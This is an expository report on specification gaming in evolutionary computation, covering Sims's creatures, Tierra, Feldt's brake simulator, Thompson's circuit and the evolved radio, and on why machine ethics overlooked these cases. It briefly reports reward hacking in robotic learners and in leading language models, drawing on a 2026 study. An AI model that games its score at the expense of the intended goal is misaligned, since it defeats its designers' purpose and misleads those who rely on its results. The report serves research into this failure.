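# Specification gaming in evolutionary computation and its absence from machine ethics

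## Basic ideas of evolutionary search and machine ethics

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science in which researchers solve problems by imitating natural selection. A program generates many candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the better ones and varies them, then repeats the process over many generations. Machine ethics is a field in which philosophers and computer scientists try to give machines the ability to make moral decisions. Evolutionary computation had its own journals and conferences by the mid-1990s, and machine ethics took shape about ten years later.

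From the 1990s on, people who ran evolutionary searches reported that candidates sometimes scored well in ways that defeated the purpose of the search. For example, simulated creatures that Karl Sims bred for speed over the ground grew tall and fell over. Meanwhile, writers on machine ethics were asking how to constrain artificial agents, and several suggested evolving such agents, but they seem not to have cited these reports. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), an early paper on methods for the field, lists twelve references. Several concern the evolution of cooperation and social norms, but none reports an evolved exploit. This report examines whether that list is typical of the field and, if so, why the two literatures stayed separate.

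### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm starts from a data structure that can represent any candidate solution to the problem in hand. This is the genome. It can be a string of bits, a list of numbers such as the connection strengths of a neural network, or a branching tree that encodes a formula or a program. The algorithm fills a population with random genomes and then runs a cycle, which Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, an encyclopedia article, sets out in much this form:

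1. Decode each genome into the thing it stands for, such as a circuit or a robot's controller, and compute a score for that thing.
2. Select parents, giving higher-scoring candidates better odds.
3. Make offspring. Mutation alters a few values in one genome at random; recombination joins parts of two.
4. Replace some or all of the old population with the offspring and return to step 1, until the scores are good enough or time runs out.

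*From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (Eiben and Smith, 2015) gives the example of a scientist who wants a formula that predicts a set of measurements. The population holds 100 formulas, each stored as a tree of symbols, and a formula's score is the inverse of its total prediction error. The algorithm draws 50 parents with probability proportional to score and pairs them at random. Each pair swaps branches to produce two offspring, for a total of 50, and mutation then replaces one branch of each offspring with a random new one. The 50 parents and 50 offspring form the next generation.

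In that cycle, only the error figure reflects what the scientist wants. Eiben and Smith point out that only the decoding of genomes and the scoring depend on the problem in an evolutionary algorithm. Selection uses only the score. Anything the designer cares about can therefore influence the result only through the decoding or the scoring. Eiben and Smith count this as a strength, because a search without an engineer's preconceptions can find designs that an expert would be unlikely to try. NASA flew one such design, an evolved antenna, on its ST5 spacecraft.

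The fitness function is the rule that computes the score. In biology, "fitness" means the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave, which observers work out after the fact. In an evolutionary algorithm, the designer sets the fitness function in advance, and its scores determine which candidates reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, compares the designer to a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals. To get a legged robot that walks steadily, for instance, an engineer might score each controller by how far the robot travels before it falls.

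In the field of artificial life, some researchers leave out the fitness function. Their programs copy themselves inside a computer and compete for processor time or memory, and those that copy themselves more successfully become more common. In the early 1990s, Thomas Ray built such a system, Tierra. He wrote a short self-copying program, allowed copying errors, and saw parasites appear that used other programs' instructions to reproduce. Altenberg stresses that such a system has no goal to optimize. The parasites were a surprise, but they were not exploiting a flawed target, because Ray had set no target. The term "digital evolution" covers work with and without a fitness function, but specification gaming can occur only when researchers breed towards a stated target.

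### Specification gaming and its two sources

The standard definition of specification gaming, from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues' *Specification gaming* (2020), is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. An earlier post, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), also applied the term to evolutionary algorithms that game their fitness function. It reserved the term for clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions, so a robot that just walks badly would not count.

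The name is therefore more recent than most of the cases it covers. The behaviour still occurs. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found it in every leading language model they tested, in most of their eight settings.

Such a result can arise in two ways. The score can miss the designer's intent, as with the Lego block, where height was a bad stand-in for stacking, or the score can be reasonable but the simulated world wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. Lehman and colleagues group their anecdotes by the same distinction, under "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging".

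The practical difference appears when someone builds the robot. A real arm can flip a real Lego block, so a physical trial reproduces the failure, and the remedy is a better scoring rule. The sliding robot would probably not move on a real floor. Its failure belongs to what evolutionary roboticists were calling the reality gap by 1995, the difference between simulator and world that makes evolved behaviour fail outside the simulator. The remedy is more accurate physics in the simulator.

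The depth of the distinction between simulator exploits and wrong rewards is debatable. Krakovna and colleagues hold that the real trouble with a simulator exploit is a false assumption about the world rather than the bug itself. Often the assumption never crossed the designer's mind, and designers can make false assumptions about real roads and real software too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) partly supports this view. It defines simulator exploitation as a case where one course of behaviour ranks above another in the simulator but below it in reality, and proves that every such case can be rewritten as a wrong reward in an accurate world. The reverse does not hold. For example, if an agent always presses one of two buttons and its reward depends only on which one it presses, two reward functions can rank the buttons differently, but no error in the simulated surroundings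 could produce that difference, because the surroundings do not affect the reward. Mathematically, then, simulator exploits are a special kind of wrong reward, though an engineer with a sliding robot still has to know whether to repair the simulator or the reward.

### The two conditions

Specification gaming needs a gap between the score and the aim, and it needs a search space large enough to contain something that exploits the gap. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made both conditions exact. Write S(x) for the score of a candidate x and V(x) for its value to the designer. The score is "hackable" over a set of candidates if the set contains some x and y with

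S(x) > S(y) and V(x) < V(y).

In words, a search can move from y to x, gain score, and leave the designer worse off.

In their illustration, a household robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally, at 1 each. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no hackable pair exists, because a worse choice never scores higher than a better one. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values those choices at 1 and 2, so the worse job gets the higher score.

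The same robot shows why the size of the search space matters. If its battery lasts for only one room, it can no longer choose the bedroom plus the kitchen, the option that exposed the flaw in the attic-only score. The score is still as wrong as before, but it can do no harm because each room is worth 1 to the owner. With a bigger battery, the unchanged score becomes hackable.

Skalse and colleagues consider policies, meaning rules that fix how likely an agent is to take each action in each situation. If the available policies include every small adjustment of some policy's probabilities, a score that does not rate them all equally is safe only if it ranks them exactly as the designer would. For finite sets of policies, they prove that some imperfect but safe score exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small condition missing from the original theorem and finds no matching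 guarantee for imperfect simulators. Genomes of limited length are finite in number, so the finite result applies to an evolutionary search over policies. This should reassure a designer only a little, because the theorem shows that a safe score exists but does not show that the designer's own score is safe.

These results concern which solutions exist in a search space, but a search may never reach them. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, where a weaker one would miss it and return one closer to what the designer intended. The absence of exploits in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence about a larger experiment scored the same way.

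This problem is related to Goodhart's law in economics, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply the name to several distinct failures, all of which involve pushing a metric until further gains on it are useless or harmful. The law was well known outside computing, so a philosopher could have arrived at the general worry about scores without reading any papers on evolved robots.

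### Machine ethics and its approaches

*Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) recorded machine ethics, machine morality, artificial morality and computational morality as names for the new subject. It deals with the conduct of machines, whereas the older field of computer ethics deals with the conduct of the people who build and use computers. Machine ethics covers what a robot nurse should do when a patient refuses a drug, for example, while computer ethics covers whether a hospital may sell the records its software collects. Evolved exploits could raise questions in both fields. Whether an engineer is negligent for shipping an evolved controller without inspecting it is a question for computer ethics, and whether selection is a sound way to produce a machine that behaves well is one for machine ethics.

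An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it acts. Allen, Varner and Zinser coined the term in 2000. The definition does not require the machine to be conscious or open to blame. Allen and colleagues emphasise behaviour, describing the aim as agents that act "as if they are moral agents".

In a top-down approach, designers build the machine's decision procedure around an ethical theory, such as the golden rule, utilitarianism or the robot laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction. A simple utilitarian machine would list its possible actions and estimate the intensity, duration and probability of the pleasure or displeasure each action would cause each person affected. It would multiply these three figures for each person, add up the products for each action, and choose the action with the highest total.

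In a bottom-up approach, designers set up conditions in which good behaviour can develop through learning, something like a child's upbringing, or evolution. They do not build in an ethical theory. Wallach names evolutionary algorithms among the available techniques and describes the process as selecting the agents that best meet some fitness criterion. Hybrid approaches combine bottom-up and top-down methods, for example by letting behaviour evolve and then constraining it with explicit rules. Wallach expected the choice of approach to depend on the available technology and the criteria for success.

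The bottom-up approach is more exposed to specification gaming, but it is not the only one at risk. Evolving a moral agent requires a fitness function that stands in for morality, and a gap between the two is hard to avoid when philosophers have not agreed on what the function should measure. The utilitarian machine also maximizes a number, and it meets both conditions for specification gaming if its estimates of pleasure are wrong somewhere and its list of actions is long.

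### What counts as drawing on the evidence

An author in machine ethics could have used the record of evolved exploits by citing a case, stating the general lesson, or changing a design because of it.

Citing a case of specification gaming means pointing to a particular system that scored well while behaving contrary to its designer's intent. General references to evolutionary computation do not count, nor do references to simulations of how cooperation evolves, which machine ethicists often cited. No one can blame an author for omitting a case that had not yet been published.

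To state the lesson, an author has to say in some form that selection on a score produces whatever earns the score, including things the designer would reject. The author need not use the term "specification gaming", which hardly anyone used before 2018. Wallach made two related remarks that fall short of this. The first was that complex software can show unanticipated behaviour. This leaves open how the software will go wrong, whereas the exploits went wrong in a particular way, by raising the score at the expense of the designer's purpose. The second, that the right goal for an evolving moral agent is unclear, comes closer. But it concerns a designer who does not know what to ask for, rather than one who asks for something definite and gets a result that meets the request but defeats its purpose.

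Changing a design is the most demanding of the three, and it counts only if the author made the change with exploits in mind. An author might propose testing evolved agents on situations that played no part in selection, or putting fixed rules over evolved behaviour. Either step would guard against some exploits. But many people favoured hybrid designs because evolution is slow, or because they wanted a machine that could give reasons for its decisions, so a hybrid design alone does not show that its author had learned from evolved exploits.

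## Evolved exploits published between 1990 and 2002

The dates below are dates of publication, because some well-known exploits reached print long after they happened. Karl Sims described his falling creatures in a 1994 paper but left out others from the same project, which launched themselves into the air by knocking two parts of their own bodies together. The usual source for those is the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. An author writing on machine ethics in 2005 could have cited the falling creatures but would probably not have known about the others.

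### Tierra's parasites

Thomas Ray described Tierra in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, published in 1991 in the proceedings of the second Artificial Life workshop. His original self-copying program was 80 instructions long. It measured its own length, requested a free block of memory that size, and copied itself into the block one instruction at a time. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest ones.

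The parasites in Tierra were 45 instructions long and had lost their copying code. Tierra programs jump by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, so a parasite's jump landed in a neighbour's copying routine, which then copied the parasite. Parasites multiplied faster than their hosts because they were shorter, but they could not reproduce without them. Resistant hosts appeared later, followed by programs that captured the parasites' processor time.

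Ray wanted to see an ecology develop in Tierra, and one did, so he had nothing to fix. Tierra had no score to game, but its parasites are relevant to any plan to breed well-behaved agents through free competition, because free competition in Tierra favoured programs that lived off others.

### Sims's virtual creatures

Sims published *Evolving Virtual Creatures* in July 1994 at SIGGRAPH, the main conference on computer graphics. Each creature was a set of jointed blocks with a network of simple computing units that drove the joints. The genome described both the body and the network, so the two evolved together. In a typical population of 300 creatures, the best fifth survived each generation, and their offspring replaced the rest. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor machine.

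Sims scored walking creatures on their horizontal speed in a test of perhaps ten simulated seconds. He notes that creatures on land could reach high speeds by simply falling over. To prevent this, he ran the simulation before the test with friction and muscles switched off, until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, later added that the creatures had grown tall and rigid and that some somersaulted to travel further.

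A simple illustration, with invented figures, shows why falling pays. Let the fitness be mean horizontal speed over 10 seconds, and let a rigid pole of height h topple about its foot. Its centre starts directly above the foot and ends up h/2 to one side, so the pole scores

(h/2) / 10 = h/20 metres per second.

A 4-metre pole scores 0.2, the same as a creature that crawls steadily at 0.2 metres per second. A 6-metre pole scores 0.3. The pole needs no muscles or controller, and a mutation can lengthen it by changing one number, whereas a crawler has to coordinate several joints. With Sims's repair, the pole is already lying flat when timing starts and scores nothing, while the crawler still scores 0.2. A longer test would also have helped. Over 100 seconds the 4-metre pole averages only 0.02, but each test takes ten times as much computing.

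Other parts of Sims's scoring rules look like similar precautions. For swimming, he measured the greatest distance from the starting point, so that a creature gained little by circling. He also gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that one initial push was not enough. He does not say whether earlier creatures had actually circled or coasted. In separate contests, pairs of creatures competed for a cube, and he made taller creatures start further back so that they could not win by toppling onto it.

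In the 1994 paper, Sims also warns that any bug that leaks energy, or even a rounding error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He calls this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one. The warning applies to simulated evolution in general, and a later reader could have used it without knowing anything about computer graphics. William Langdon's online bibliography of genetic programming quotes the warning in its entry for Sims.

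Sims gives no example of such a bug in the paper. The two examples that people now associate with his creatures come from the 2018 account by Lehman and colleagues. In the first, swimming creatures reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. An early version of the simulator used Euler's method, which advances the simulation in small time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This is accurate enough for slow movements, but the errors grow with speed.

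A weight on a spring shows the effect. If the weight should oscillate at ω radians per second and each step lasts Δt seconds, Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)².

With time steps of a thirtieth of a second, a slow swing at ω = 3 gains 1% more energy per step, while a fast one at ω = 30 doubles its energy. A real spring would gain none. A simulated creature can therefore gain energy from numerical error by trembling quickly, and selection for speed favours creatures that do this.

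The second bug let creatures jump through an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air when two corners of their bodies touched in a particular way. In another version of the story, creatures grew paddles and moved along by hitting themselves.

These are recollections from 24 years later, but Sims put his name to them, and the 1994 paper is consistent with the first. The simulator in that paper uses a more accurate method than Euler's, one that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary. This is what one would expect if Sims had found the twitching creatures and replaced Euler's method before he wrote the paper.

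### Simulated robots and the reality gap

A creature that breaks the laws of physics is a nuisance for an animator, but it makes the search worthless for someone who intends to build a robot. Roboticists had begun to discuss this problem before Sims published.

*Artificial Life and Real Robots*, by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, considers how one might evolve control programs for robots. It was published in 1992 in the proceedings of the first European Conference on Artificial Life. Brooks thought it nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because simulators could not reproduce real sensing and movement closely enough. He also feared that researchers would spend effort on problems that arise only in simulation.

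Brooks's argument applies to any program developed in a simulator, including a hand-written one. Sims's warning adds the effect of selection. A simulator's errors may help or hurt a hand-written program by accident, but an evolutionary search favours candidates that benefit from them.

Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, at the University of Sussex, tested a remedy in *Noise and the Reality Gap*, a paper for the third European Conference on Artificial Life in 1995. They built a simulation of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, from measurements of the real one, and evolved neural networks to make it avoid obstacles or seek light. They ran the simulation with no random noise in the sensors and motors, with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. They then loaded the evolved networks into a physical Khepera and compared its behaviour with the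 simulated robot's.

The match was very good when the simulated noise was realistic and poorer when the noise was absent or doubled. Without noise, a network can come to depend on a precision that real sensors lack. With doubled noise, it can come to depend on the noise itself, for example by relying on random jitter to shake the robot loose from a corner, and the real robot does not jitter enough. Adding as much noise as possible is therefore not a safe rule.

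In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (*Adaptive Behavior*, 1997), Jakobi divided a simulation into the features that the robot's behaviour should depend on, which the designer models with some care, and everything else, which the designer varies at random from one test to the next. A controller that relies on the randomised features scores well in some tests and badly in others, so selection favours controllers that ignore them. Jakobi used this method to evolve a controller for a Khepera robot that had to remember which side a light had been on and turn the corresponding way at a junction. The controller worked on the physical robot.

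Of the work published in this period, Jakobi's comes closest to a general method against simulator exploits. The designer decides which features the robot may use and randomizes the rest, so he does not have to find each bug. However, he cannot randomize an assumption he does not know he has made, and randomizing the simulator does not fix a score that rewards the wrong thing. In the pole example, a tall pole that falls over still scores h/20 when the friction of the floor changes in every test, as long as its foot does not slip.

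### Feldt's aircraft brake

Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, evolved programs to stop aircraft on a runway. An incoming aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer sets the pressure of the brakes on the drums. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), published in *IEE Proceedings – Software*, describes the experiment. Feldt wanted to produce many different programs for the same task, hoping that they would not all fail in the same situation.

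Each program set the brake pressure after every 10 metres of cable, and a simulator modelled the landings of aircraft weighing between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms. The score was a sum of penalties, so a perfect score was zero. Penalties were large if the aircraft ran beyond 335 metres, the force in the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons, the pilot experienced more than 2.8 g, or the force on the aircraft's hook exceeded its structural limit. The search used 25 test landings. Feldt then tried the best program from each of 80 runs on 10,000 landings.

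Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, describe an early version of this work from 1997, in which Feldt evolved programs to brake landing aircraft. He expected slow progress, but the search almost immediately produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. He found no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the simulator. Some programs braked so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no strain on the cable, the hook or the pilot, so a landing that would have torn the aircraft apart received a perfect score.

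The anecdote's title refers to floating-point overflow, but a floating-point number that grows too large normally becomes "infinity" rather than wrapping round to a small value as a whole number would. Either the simulator converted the force to a whole number at some point, or the recollection simplifies the mechanism.

The 1998 article does not mention the overflow in its account of the experiment, and the results it reports are far from suspiciously good. The 80 programs failed in 13% of landings on average; the best failed in 392 of 10,000 and the worst in 3,609. These look like figures from a simulator without the fault. An earlier printed account of the overflow may exist, because Feldt also wrote a longer technical report in September 1998 and a doctoral thesis based on that report and later papers (Feldt, 2002).

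Readers of Feldt's article would have learned a related lesson, that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because every evolved program depends on it, which makes it a single point of failure. Feldt does not explain what led him to this and, unlike Sims, does not say that selection will exploit the errors. But the article does raise the question of what happens when the scoring is wrong.

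In a workshop paper the following year, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) analysed 400 evolved brake controllers to examine the requirements themselves. None of the programs cheated, but many failed in clusters close to certain combinations of mass and speed because the official requirements gave the hook's maximum force only at particular points. Feldt suggested asking the client whether this was intended. Some programs protected the pilot but overran the runway, while others stopped in time but endangered the pilot, which showed that the two requirements conflicted. Feldt proposed that engineers run an evolutionary search early in a project, when a mistaken requirement is still easy to correct. Anyone who wanted to test a written specification of good behaviour could use the same procedure.

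### Thompson's tone-discriminating circuit

Testing each candidate on physical equipment removes the simulator and its bugs. Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, did this with electronic circuits. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) reports the first circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip, whose components a computer can rewire by changing the contents of a memory. He presented the paper at the first conference on evolvable systems in 1996, and Springer published the proceedings the next year.

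The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, where 1,800 bits configured the 100 cells and their connections. He allowed no clock and no external parts. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the tones vary, so many people thought the task impossible.

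To score a circuit, the computer played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If I₁ is the total of the five readings for the low tone and I₁₀ the total for the high tone, the fitness was proportional to

| k₁I₁ − k₁₀I₁₀ |,

where k₁ and k₁₀ are fixed constants. A circuit that responded differently to the two tones scored well.

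Thompson at first set both constants to 1, which led to a case of specification gaming. The simplest possible circuit, which connects the input straight to the output, should score zero because both tones spend half their time at high voltage. But the integrator was slightly sensitive to frequency, so the two totals differed and the useless circuit earned a small score. The search got stuck on this circuit because any small change lowered the score. Thompson fixed the scoring by measuring the effect and choosing the constants so that a straight connection scored exactly zero. His values imply that the integrator had read the low tone about 0.7% higher than the high one.

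With the corrected score, a population of 50 circuits ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100 the best circuit did the task without visible errors. To find out how it worked, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without spoiling the circuit's behaviour, which left 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them, and fixing one of them made it fail badly. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which engineers normally try to prevent.

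The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the experiment. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady. When he moved the circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. A different member of the final population did almost perfectly there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored full performance. In 1997 he predicted that the circuit would have problems on a different chip of the same model, and later tests, published by 1999, confirmed that it performed worse.

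Thompson's final circuit differs from Sims's fallers, though retellings often group them together. The circuit did what Thompson asked, under the conditions in which he tested it. He had deliberately removed the usual design rules to see what the search would do with the physics of the chip, and he was pleased with the result. The circuit counts as specification gaming only if the designer also wanted it to work on other chips and at other temperatures, but left that out of the test. An engineer who meant to manufacture the circuit would have wanted both. The straight connection from input to output is a clearer example of specification gaming, but retellings seldom mention it.

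Thompson concluded from the temperature and position tests that an unconstrained search can produce circuits too closely tailored to the exact conditions in which they evolved. To prevent this, he planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on its performance across all of them. Jakobi's method applies the same principle to simulations. Thompson warned that the plan might not succeed, because no one can test every combination of conditions. He returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998), at the next conference in the series.

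### The evolved radio

Thompson's colleague Paul Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect transistors in any combination through electronic switches. He tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, that would run at 25 kilohertz without capacitors. Bird and Layzell reported the result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a paper they presented at the 2002 Congress on Evolutionary Computation in Honolulu.

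A random arrangement of transistors almost never oscillates. In preliminary runs Layzell rewarded only real oscillation, and every candidate scored so badly that selection had nothing to work with. He therefore also gave credit for the strength of any output, even noise. For a circuit with average output strength a and average frequency f, the fitness was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

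when f was above 60 hertz, and simply a otherwise. Here k is a constant, f_target is 25 kilohertz, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is right. The 20 readings together covered two thousandths of a second.

Ten of 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but the researchers found that their output was weak and its frequency unstable. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The signals were steady enough for two thousandths of a second to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. The circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near.

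Layzell wanted a circuit that generates a signal, but his score rewarded the presence of a signal, whatever its source. The experiment used no simulator, so the radio is good evidence that physical testing does not by itself prevent exploits. Physical equipment may offer more of them, since a simulated laboratory contains only what the programmer put in. Layzell's other circuits support this. Some worked only while he had an oscilloscope connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Others stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, though they worked again once the computer had reloaded them.

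Bird and Layzell write that evolution on unconstrained hardware "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". They report no fix because they considered the radio a success. They wanted to know how new senses arise in nature, and the circuit had acquired a sense that nobody designed. They compare it with a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which metal threads grew through a chemical solution until the device could distinguish one sound from another. They advise builders of robot sensors to constrain evolution less, while accepting that the results may not work elsewhere.

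The true oscillators produced at least 100 millivolts and the radios only 10 to 50, so a rule that gave no credit below 100 would have excluded the radios. But it would also have removed the credit for weak output, without which the search could not start. Similarly, Thompson's experiments had failed when he scored circuits only on whether their output was above or below a threshold, and he needed a score that rewarded very small improvements. Feldt added a "guiding" penalty to distinguish programs that almost stopped the aircraft from those that did nothing to stop it. An evolutionary search needs partial credit, which rewards something other than the goal. Specifying the goal exactly therefore does not solve the problem, because a search may be unable to learn from an exact specification.

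### What reached a wider public

All of these papers appeared in publications for engineers, computer scientists or artificial life researchers. A philosopher in 2002 would have had little reason to read the proceedings of a conference on evolvable hardware. But magazines and websites described some of the cases for a general audience, often emphasizing mystery or ingenuity.

Clive Davidson wrote about Thompson's circuit for *New Scientist* in 1997. His article opens with a researcher saying "go" and "stop" into a microphone without knowing how his circuit tells the words apart. *Discover* reported that Thompson and Inman Harvey disagreed about consciousness. Harvey argued that people will more readily regard an evolved robot as conscious because they cannot analyse how it works, but Thompson was not persuaded. In September 2002, Boing Boing covered the radio experiment under the headline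 *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio*.

That headline presents the radio as an invention, so a reader could easily miss that the circuit had failed at its assigned task. Harvey's argument raises a question philosophers would recognize, but it is about what evolved machines might be rather than whether selection delivers what a designer wants. One sentence in Sims's paper had stated the general lesson by 1994, and several engineers had independently reached versions of it by 2002. A machine ethicist would probably have had to read the technical papers to find it.

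| Case | First known in print | Venue | Did the authors draw a general lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray: parasites in Tierra | 1991 | *Artificial Life II* | About evolving ecologies; none about scores |
| Brooks: warning about simulated robots (no exploit) | 1992 | First European Conference on Artificial Life | Yes: success in simulation will rarely carry over to real robots |
| Sims: creatures that fall over | 1994 | SIGGRAPH | Yes: evolving creatures will exploit any simulator bug |
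| Sims: twitching and self-collision | 2018, from recollection | Collection by Lehman and colleagues | The 1994 warning covers both, without describing them |
| Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey: noise in simulated robots | 1995 | Third European Conference on Artificial Life | Yes: controllers can come to depend on unrealistic noise levels |
| Thompson: straight connection; tone circuit | 1997 | First conference on evolvable systems | Yes: circuits can become too closely tailored to test conditions |
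| Feldt: overflow in the brake simulator | 2018, from recollection; possibly earlier | Collection by Lehman and colleagues | In part: the 1998 article requires error-free evaluation |
| Bird and Layzell: evolved radio | 2002 | Congress on Evolutionary Computation | Yes: evolution may use any physical property that affects the circuit |

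## Evolved agents in ethics and safety papers, 1992 to 2004

Some writers on ethics and software safety took an interest in simulated evolution while Sims and Thompson were publishing their results. Philosophers used it to explain how moral behaviour could arise among selfish agents. Diana Gordon, a computer scientist at a US Navy laboratory, saw it as a source of unpredictable changes that agents should check against formal constraints. Andreas Matthias, at the University of Kassel in Germany, argued that simulated evolution left programmers with so little control that nobody could fairly blame them for the results.

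### Moral behaviour from repeated games

Most of the philosophical work started from the prisoner's dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous with *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

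When the same players meet repeatedly, a strategy can respond to earlier moves. Axelrod invited people to submit strategies to computer tournaments. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

A ten-round game shows how tit-for-tat can spread. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and score 30 each, while two constant defectors score 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a constant defector, it scores 0 in the first round and the defector scores 5. Both then score 1 in each of the other nine rounds, for totals of 9 and 14.

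| Score over ten rounds | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 10 |

The defector wins the direct encounter by 14 to 9, but selection acts on a player's average over all its encounters. Suppose that a fraction p of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and players meet at random. The average scores are then

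tit-for-tat: 30p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 21p

defector: 14p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 4p.

Tit-for-tat does better when 17p > 1, which means when it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. If higher scorers leave more copies, tit-for-tat takes over above that share and dies out below it. For a game of n rounds the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which is 1/197 for 100 rounds. In a two-round game, tit-for-tat can never get ahead.

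The philosopher Peter Danielson brought this kind of model into moral philosophy with *Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtual Games* (1992). His robots were short computer programs that played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They could inspect each other's decision rules, so even in a single round a program could cooperate on condition that its partner would too. Danielson wanted to know whether an agent that forgoes some profitable acts can serve its own interests better than one that never does, since that would give a selfish agent a reason to become moral.

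Danielson later edited *Modeling Rationality, Morality, and Evolution* (1998), a collection of papers by philosophers and scientists. In his own chapter, he used genetic programming to produce players. At least one moral philosopher was therefore evolving programs the year Feldt published his evolved aircraft brakes.

In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser discussed such simulations as one possible way to build an artificial moral agent, which gave the models a new purpose. Axelrod wanted to explain cooperation and Danielson wanted to justify it, so both could study the game for its own sake. If someone breeds agents in a game to use them elsewhere, the winners must also behave well outside the game.

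### Why the game models seldom revealed gaming

Success in a standard prisoner's dilemma model means a high payoff. If defectors take over, nothing has gone wrong, and the researcher has learned something about the conditions for cooperation. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the score S and the designer's value V are the same function, so no candidate can raise one while lowering the other.

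The set of strategies is also usually small and fixed. A population of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, for example, contains only the behaviours that the modeller wrote. The players have no bodies that could fall over and no power supply through which they could affect each other.

Suppose the ten-round game also includes a player that uses tit-for-tat for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth. Against tit-for-tat it scores 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, two more than tit-for-tat earns against itself, so it can spread through a cooperative population. Two of these players score only 28 each against each other. A player that defects in the last two rounds scores 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 against one of them, so it can spread in turn, and cooperation can unravel from the end of the game backwards.

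A theorist would call this the correct analysis of a game with a known length. For someone who ran the model to breed cooperative machines, it would be specification gaming, because the newcomer profits from a fixed number of rounds that the designer may have chosen for convenience. Axelrod knew about the end-game effect and made the length of the game uncertain in his second tournament. Jakobi later applied a similar idea to simulated robots by randomizing the features he did not want their behaviour to depend on.

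An experiment Axelrod published in 1987 produced something like Thompson's overfitted circuit. A genetic algorithm evolved prisoner's dilemma strategies against eight fixed opponents. In about a quarter of the runs, the strategies outscored tit-for-tat, mainly by exploiting one of the eight. Axelrod cautioned that they might do badly against other opponents. A philosopher who followed this literature could have learned that evolution fits agents to the test they face. But exploiting an opponent is a legitimate way to win a prisoner's dilemma, so the example would not have looked like a failure of the method.

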